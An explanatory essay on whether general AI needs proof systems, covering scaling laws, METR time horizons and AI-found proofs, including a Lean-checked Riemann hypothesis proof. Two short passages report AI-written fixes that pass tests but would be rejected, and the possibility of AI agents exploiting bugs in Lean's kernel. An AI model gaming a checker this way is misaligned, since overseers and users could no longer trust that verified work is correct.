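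Incompleteness applies more directly to the prover than to the network. Lean's logic is a system of the type Gödel described, so if it is consistent, there are statements it can't settle, including its own consistency. An LLM doesn't work from a consistent set of axioms and may assert something in one answer and deny it in another. This doesn't help it determine what Lean can't prove, but it can generate guesses, and it might suggest a new axiom that would settle one of those statements. Lean could then check what follows from the axiom, but not whether the axiom is true. In Joscha Bach's loop, another part of the system, or a person, would have to decide whether to add it to the core.

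Alonzo Church and Alan Turing found a related limit in 1936. No program can decide, for every pair of statements in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether one follows from the other. Xu and colleagues list this among the problems that every LLM must sometimes get wrong, but any dedicated theorem prover that has to answer yes or no must also sometimes answer wrongly or run forever. Other problems on their list are solvable but slow. For example, a program can settle any statement about whole numbers that involves addition but not multiplication, though the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. This limit applies to any program, so attaching a symbolic solver to a network does not remove it.

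These limits don't force a system to say anything false. For example, mathematicians have proved that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Suzuki and colleagues point out that a good answer to whether it is true is that the usual axioms don't settle it. But no program can determine for every statement whether it is undecidable, so a careful system will sometimes have to say only that it has not found a proof yet.

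These limits don't affect the checking of a given proof, which remains mechanical. In principle, a program could also find proofs mechanically, by going through every possible text in order of length and checking each. It would eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it would never stop. Even when a proof exists, the search can take a very long time. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 symbols, and a proof of that length is short by Lean's standards.

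A generator can make proof search feasible by proposing likely proofs, which is a good reason to expect a generator and a checker to work well together in mathematics. This does not show that a network needs a checker to find the same proofs or to be right about them.

### Do philosophical arguments do better?

Some writers argue that neural networks are the wrong kind of system for intelligence, whatever they can compute. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) argues that AGI cannot emerge from current neural networks at any scale. Bui describes a network as a "sophisticated sponge", a fixed function that absorbs patterns but cannot reorganize its own structure. He also thinks the universal approximation theorem is about the wrong level of abstraction, since matching a function's outputs leaves out the organization that makes a system intelligent.

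Bui is right that the universal approximation theorem proves little about intelligence. But his own case is conceptual and includes no theorem showing that a network with a fixed structure must fail at some task. A model's weights do stay fixed while it answers, as Richard Sutton also complains, but results on chain of thought show that a network with fixed weights can carry out any computation if it can write notes. Anyone who concludes that such a network still lacks intelligence must assume that intelligence depends on internal organization as well as on what a system can do. Chen and the other *Nature* commentators would reject that assumption. Bui proposes a richer architecture, and adding a fixed proof checker would not obviously provide one.

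Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They say that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system, which form a complex system, and that mathematics cannot predict well enough how such systems behave. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that their argument shows at most a practical limit of current methods. Landgrebe and Smith often write of "existing" or "known" mathematics, which leaves open the possibility that someone will invent better mathematics.

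Rapaport also questions whether emulation is necessary. Emulating a person means going through the same internal steps, while simulating one only means producing the same results, which is all most AI researchers want. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't have it either, and that the useful comparison is the number of serious accidents. This is a good reply, and it also counts against the view that a machine must be able to prove its beliefs before it can be generally intelligent.

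John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment from 1980, helps advocates of hybrids even less. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for matching symbols, and concluded that following such rules is not understanding. If Searle is right, his conclusion applies to Lean at least as clearly as to an LLM, since a proof checker only matches symbols according to rules.

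### What remains of the impossibility claim?

Theoretical results give good reason to doubt that a network could be generally intelligent if it must answer immediately, without writing notes first. They also give good reason to expect errors from any system that must always answer. Neither result rules out general intelligence in a network that can write notes and decline to answer, and most of today's leading models can do both.

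To show that AGI needs a proof system, a theorem would have to identify something that general intelligence requires and that a deep network can do only with a prover. The results on expressive power make this unlikely, because a network with a long enough chain of thought can in principle imitate any efficient checker. A trained network might still imitate the checker badly. A few people can read Lean's small core and convince themselves that it accepts only valid steps, but nobody can yet do this for a network with billions of weights. Experiments are needed to measure how often a trained network makes mistakes and how much an outside checker would help.

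## Has scaling kept improving models?

Models have kept improving, and in 2026 the kind of progress that scaling laws describe sped up sharply. But besides adding parameters, data and computation, developers found better methods, trained models with automatic graders and gave them tools, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from scaling.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's size and the amount of training data to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Developers give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". They do this for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm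 of each probability and average the results. A 10% probability for "chocolate" gives a loss of 2.3 for that token, and a 50% probability gives 0.7.

The best-known law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models to find it. People call it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built with its help:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and a determine how much loss a limited number of parameters adds, and B and b do the same for limited data. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

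| Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.75 |

The top row is Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and the row below it is Chinchilla. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two models took about the same amount. Chinchilla did better because Gopher, like other models of the time, was too big for its data. Making both the model and its data ten times bigger takes a hundred times the computation and lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, which halves the distance to E. Another hundredfold increase roughly halves it again. The constants are uncertain. A 2024 reanalysis by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues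 put E at about 1.82, and the original constants already give the 700-billion-parameter model a loss below that.

The law predicts a model's loss, not its abilities. A loss of 1.94 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and 1.81 means about six. We can't tell from either number whether the model can write a working program. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

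A model can also be capable even when its loss is very high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

### The acceleration of 2026

Leading AI companies used to keep their losses secret. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record since GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a network to predict data. ("Log-perplexity", the quantity OpenAI published, is another name for loss.)

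The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the following nine months than in the three years before.

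A scaling law with fixed constants predicts the opposite. If a developer starts with Chinchilla and multiplies its computation by five each year, the 2022 formula predicts that the loss will fall by about 0.05 in the first year, 0.04 in the second and 0.03 in the third. A fall of 0.156 in one year would take about 800 times the computation. The constants for OpenAI's code must be different, since code is more predictable than ordinary text, but the returns still diminish. No company can expand its computing power fast enough to turn such a slowdown into a sevenfold acceleration, so OpenAI must also have found better methods, unless the measurements are flawed.

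Better methods have long helped improve language models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 90% interval is wide, from 2 to 22 months. At the eight-month rate, better methods have the same effect as multiplying computation by 2.8 every year.

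Many of the improvements seem to come from the data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of publicly known model designs and public training texts from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Large models may behave differently, but if the result holds for them, a lot of the improvement that looks like scaling comes from choosing and cleaning text well, which relies on human judgment more than Richard Sutton recommends.

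gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for a less dramatic explanation of the timing, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had been using for pretraining. If this explanation is right, the steep part of the curve shows OpenAI catching up after a delay, and we shouldn't expect progress to continue at the same rate. The explanation fits the dates well, and we can't rule it out using a single company's curve.

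The measurements might also be misleading. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration, but notes that the figures may not be adjusted for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which could distort comparisons between GPT-4 and later models. That would not explain a change in 2026 unless OpenAI switched tokenizers again.

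On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

### The plateau that people expected

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later he told a major AI conference that pretraining as we know it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. Gary Marcus said that LLMs had reached a point of diminishing returns. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's biggest model at the time, disappointed many users in early 2025, and so did GPT-5 that August. Cal Newport then asked in *The New Yorker* what would happen if AI did not get much better.

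Models have kept improving, and at a faster rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into a single index of capability. The best score on it grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* points out that people were saying at the time that pretraining had hit a wall. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored about 159 in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

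OpenAI's loss record suggests that the pessimists were partly right about pretraining but wrong about what would follow from it. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5.2, from late 2025. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and had a lower loss, about the same as GPT-5.5 achieved in 2026. So adding size still reduced loss, as the law predicts, but it wasn't the best use of OpenAI's money at the time. Raschka takes the same chart as evidence that pretraining never plateaued and merely became boring, while reinforcement learning got the attention.

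Sutskever's forecast has been more accurate than the others. He expected something else to replace scaled-up pretraining, and for a while it did. But pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, so a prediction that it was finished would now look wrong.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

Sarma and colleagues note that the most popular tests often become too easy within two years. METR therefore measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

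METR times people on a large set of software tasks and then has each model attempt every task, about eight times in the version that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. It fits a curve to the results, which we can write as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and *s* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *s* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

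In March 2025, METR's original paper put the horizon of the best models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March expected more than 100 hours.

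The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those it had to estimate how long a person would take. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once.

Other analysts have found further reasons not to take individual horizons literally. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averaged only the successful human attempts. Counting the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that for AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks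 that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both look like a tenfold gain on METR's chart. The trend is real, but a straight line on that chart does not mean that ability has progressed steadily.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

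Progress on real work looks slower. In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when staff gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI.

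Naam's comparison is a good argument against forecasts that treat METR's horizons as a measure of ordinary work. It is weaker evidence against METR's measurements, because it uses extrapolated horizons and the tasks differ. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions and a clear way to score the result, while a task at a company may depend on things that nobody wrote down. Doubling the success rate in seven months is also fast by normal standards.

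### Which weaknesses remain?

Reliability is still very uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of the 19 long tasks in METR's older set. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's mathematics tests in September but not its software engineering tests.

Models also do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even in programming, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed their projects' automatic tests, according to a March 2026 study described in METR's *Notes*. Such false passes make an unsound checker risky, although maintainers can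 also reject a working fix because its code is hard to read.

Models still do not learn continually from experience, because their weights stay fixed after release. METR's time horizons do not measure this weakness, since a model gains nothing from its earlier attempts. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores show that good notes can make up for some of this weakness within a single game. They do not show whether notes would let a model improve at a job over several months, as a new employee does, and a test of that would have to run for months.

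The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how much LLMs depend on data. By one common estimate, a child hears about 100 million words by the early teens, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If we put 100 million tokens into the formula and leave the size at 70 billion parameters, the loss rises from 1.94 to about 4.1. That is equivalent to choosing among more than 60 equally likely tokens instead of seven. This extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the formula, and the best current methods would do better, but they are unlikely to have closed a gap this large. A model can learn much faster, as Astra did with the ARC puzzle games, but only after training on vast amounts of text.

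### How much of this progress came from the network?

Pretraining loss comes closest to measuring the network alone, because the model predicts text without tools, written-out reasoning or help from a checker. The sharp fall in 2026 is therefore good evidence that networks were still getting better at prediction, and it counts against the view that they had reached a limit.

For most of the other gains, it is unclear how much came from the network. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2025, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which for models like o3 relies heavily on problems that a program can grade. o3 also writes a long chain of thought before answering.

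The timing of the accelerations suggests the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused each company's single speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's study of Anthropic instead attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Even then, the help came from models that developers had trained with graders and equipped with tools.

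Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of capability, mainly because of reasoning models. Progress continued at a steady rate on the fourth, WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at this kind of task, so the lack of tools may not be the reason for the difference.

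In 2026, a sudden break also appeared in OpenAI's loss but not in Epoch AI's capability index. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. If they are right, a network can become much better at prediction before that shows in what it can do.

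Pachocki would say that reinforcement learning mostly brings out intelligence that pretraining has already produced. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. The pretrained network is essential in both views, but they differ on how much more it has to improve. To measure how much automatic graders and tools each contribute, a developer could train copies of the same network with and without the graders, then test every copy with and without tools, giving them all the same memory and computation. The results would still provide little evidence about proof systems in particular, because many of the graders companies use are software tests and answer keys, which cannot prove anything.

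## What do AI proofs in mathematics show about the need for proof systems?

AI systems have found hard proofs both with and without a formal proof checker, so discovery in mathematics doesn't always require a proof system. But mathematicians sometimes need one to trust a proof. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was far too long for anyone to read. Other mathematicians accepted it within a day because programs had checked every step.

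Mathematics comes closest to a direct test of Joscha Bach's proposal to pair a generative model with a proof system. Systems that write proofs in English and systems that write them in Lean have attempted the same olympiad problems.

### Olympiad problems, with and without Lean

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind attempted the problems with AlphaProof, a system much like the one Christian Szegedy had proposed four years earlier. "Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning", a 2025 paper in *Nature*, describes how AlphaProof works.

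First, a version of Gemini, Google's LLM, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were wrong, but they could still be used as practice problems. A second, smaller network then tried to prove or disprove each statement in Lean.

Lean keeps a list of the goals still to prove. Suppose the goal is that the sum of two odd numbers, a and b, is even. The network takes the goal as input and generates commands called tactics. One tactic rewrites a as 2k + 1 and b as 2m + 1. Another supplies k + m + 1 as half of the sum, which leaves the goal 2k + 1 + 2m + 1 = 2(k + m + 1), and a third finishes the proof by algebra. If the network supplies k + m instead, the algebra fails and the search tries something else. The network also estimates how far each unfinished proof is from completion, so the search can concentrate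 on the promising ones.

Whenever the search succeeded, AlphaProof trained on the result, which enabled it to handle harder statements. For the hardest contest problems, it also generated many variations of each problem, such as special cases, and trained on those before returning to the original. Lean therefore checked AlphaProof's work in training and during the search, and a solution counted only if Lean accepted it.

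People translated the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate hybrid system, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

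A year later, AI systems no longer needed Lean to get a better score. An experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems, for a gold-medal score of 35, by writing proofs in English within the contest's time limits. Three former medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, and the IMO's coordinators graded Google's. Aristotle, a Lean-based system from the startup Harmonic, solved the same five problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which also uses Lean, scored 30 during the contest and finished a fifth problem afterwards. None of the four systems solved the sixth.

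This comparison shows that a system can reach gold-medal standard without using a formal language while solving the problems. It was not a controlled experiment, since the systems differed in their models, computing power and time. The comparison also leaves open whether a system could reach that standard without any checker, because neither OpenAI nor Google published enough about its training to rule out that a program, perhaps even a proof checker, graded some of the practice problems.

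AFP's "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" reported that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced in July 2026 that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's olympiad problems. NDTV reported that seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores. It isn't clear from the scores alone whether either system used formal proof, so they don't support one design over the other. But the olympiad is now too easy to separate the best systems, so any remaining advantage of proof systems has to show up in research.

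### Research results that people could check

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. A large square grid with a spacing of 1 has about two such pairs for every point. A spacing of 1/5 gives about six, because 3² + 4² = 5², so points three steps across and four steps up from each other are also one unit apart. Well-chosen finer grids give even more pairs per point, but the number grows very slowly, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

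Refuting this requires an infinite family of better arrangements and a proof that they are better, so measuring one arrangement could not settle it. The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." that nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof. Bach gives that job to the prover.

The Jacobian conjecture needed even less checking. It concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y). The polynomial rule (u, v) → (u − v², v) undoes it. A standard calculation with derivatives gives the factor by which a rule scales area or volume near each point. In this example, the factor is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the factor is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial rule undoes the first.

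By July 2026, a counterexample from the AI model Claude Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check a counterexample, a reader calculates the polynomial map's Jacobian determinant to confirm that it is a nonzero constant, then confirms that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. In "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample", the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A generator and a tester should work well together on such a problem, but the tester only has to do algebra.

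The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is one of two results from the fall that had both formal and human checks. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has certified the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who proposed the conjecture, writes in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" that human experts have gone through and understood it.

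The other, which OpenAI released in October, is a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but its members, including Douglas and Gross, said in "Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory" that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Lean and similar proof checkers could not have detected this problem, because they check whether each step is valid and don't record who thought of it.

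### What does a check in Lean establish?

In October 2026 OpenAI also released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, used them as his main example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about how to read claims that a proof has been checked in Lean. By mid-November, three of the papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. That is under 1% of the papers without code, but the true share with errors could be higher, since few people can have read most of them carefully.

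Lean code is not a guarantee either, because it may prove something other than the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem for which Lean raises no error. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The mistake would eventually be found because no one could prove this version. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean can then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

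Some of the code does not attempt the main theorem. Buzzard counted about 38 such cases among the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who sees "checked in Lean" on such a paper could easily believe that Lean had checked the main theorem.

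A written proof and a formal proof can also differ when both reach the same theorem. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *No. 035* (Torres, 2026), an annotated guide to AI in science, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but anyone who studies the written proof is studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

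The checker itself can have faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar produced an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that must approve every step, and an independent checker called nanoda also accepted it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

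For a while in 2026, Lean was not quite a sound verifier. This was less dangerous in practice than it sounds. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. But AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and Breitner thought the real remedy was a checker whose own reliability has been proved.

Breitner built a verified proof checker for Lean, called con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that Claude wrote the program and proved it consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision, and that Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Breitner then used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same checking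 algorithm. A fault in the software that runs one version is very unlikely to affect the other. De Moura announced both versions in October, five weeks before they were needed for the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

For a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and a standard extension gives it a value where this sum does not approach a finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every s at which the function equals zero, other than −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of ½. The numbers with this real part form the critical line.

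The zeros determine how much the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, for example, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate is off by at most about a million.

Claude had already made partial progress in August 2026. Someone at Anthropic asked it to resolve the hypothesis, and in the attempt it improved a bound on a closely related question about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the bound rose from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of the company's mathematicians examined the argument while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

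One of those two mathematicians was Levent Alpöge, who had planned since he was a student to work on the problem. On November 20, 2026, he announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized version for a family of related functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. Its timeline begins on October 6, with a result announced by OpenAI, and ends on November 16.

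Alpöge steered the search by analogy with a simpler version of the Riemann hypothesis, for function fields, which mathematicians proved long ago. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary method for that version that counts points using repeated zeros. Suppose a polynomial of degree 100 equals zero at every point you want to count. It has at most 100 zeros, so there are at most 100 points. If you can make each point a zero repeated five times, there are at most 20 points, and more repetition lowers the bound further.

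It is hard to find anything like a repeated zero among the whole numbers, because you detect one in a polynomial by differentiating, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had been combining two quite different ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to the part of number theory where the same combination might work. That led them to theta lifts, which turn functions with one set of symmetries into functions with another. In a chain of lifts, each lift would imitate one more repetition of a zero.

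Claude then suggested that, for a sum over prime powers up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this line alone to astonish other mathematicians and said there were tens of such moments. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced" him, and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics it was using. So he supplied the goal, the analogy and the early direction, while Claude supplied much of the technical invention and nearly all of the detail.

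*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the finished proof into three steps:

1. The chains of lifts show that a certain weighted sum over primes stays below a ceiling throughout some very long stretches of numbers, which occur arbitrarily far out.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the sum through this ceiling somewhere in one of those stretches, so there are no such zeros.
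3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line. If there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. A written version of the whole argument was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge thought it would be absurd to publish that, so he released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

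The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and Lean's own kernel, con-leche, its Rust translation and several third-party checkers had all accepted the exported proof. The export was a passive copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records a separate check on university servers. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. If any file had contained the hard step as an unproved assumption, that assumption would have appeared as a fourth axiom.

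People still had to confirm that the formal statement was the right one. Suppose someone had defined the zeta function only where its sum converges, which is where the real part of s is greater than 1. The function has no zeros there, so "Every zero has a real part of ½" would be vacuously true, and all the checkers would have accepted a proof of a few lines.

In this case, Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Only people could confirm that Mathlib's zeta function is the one Riemann wrote about, because the programs just compared one formal statement with another. The statement was also written before the proof, by people with no stake in the result, so nobody had an opportunity to make it easier to prove.

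On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein puts the compact edition at about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and reports that six kernels accepted it. A checker such as Lean tests whether a proof is valid, not how much of it is unnecessary. The readable edition is several times longer than the compact one and has been hard to shorten further. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye 2026) reports that after more than 2,000 further changes, the part of the code that the final theorem depends on had shrunk by only 1.5%.

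### Were proof systems needed to find the results?

In the table, "at least afterwards" means that a formal check took place but that the public accounts don't show how much it also guided the search.

| Result | Source of the ideas | What checked them | When | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, IMO 2024 | Network that proposes steps in Lean | Lean | Training and search | Problems, translation into Lean |
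| OpenAI and Google, IMO 2025 | LLMs writing in English | Human graders | Afterwards; little known about training | Problems, grading |
| Aristotle and Seed-Prover, IMO 2025 | Networks that write Lean | Lean | During the search | Problems |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026 | AI systems | Not clear from the scores | Not clear from the scores | Problems |
| Unit distance, May 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians | Afterwards | Problem, checking |
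| Jacobian, July 2026 | Claude Fable | A short calculation | Afterwards | Problem, checking |
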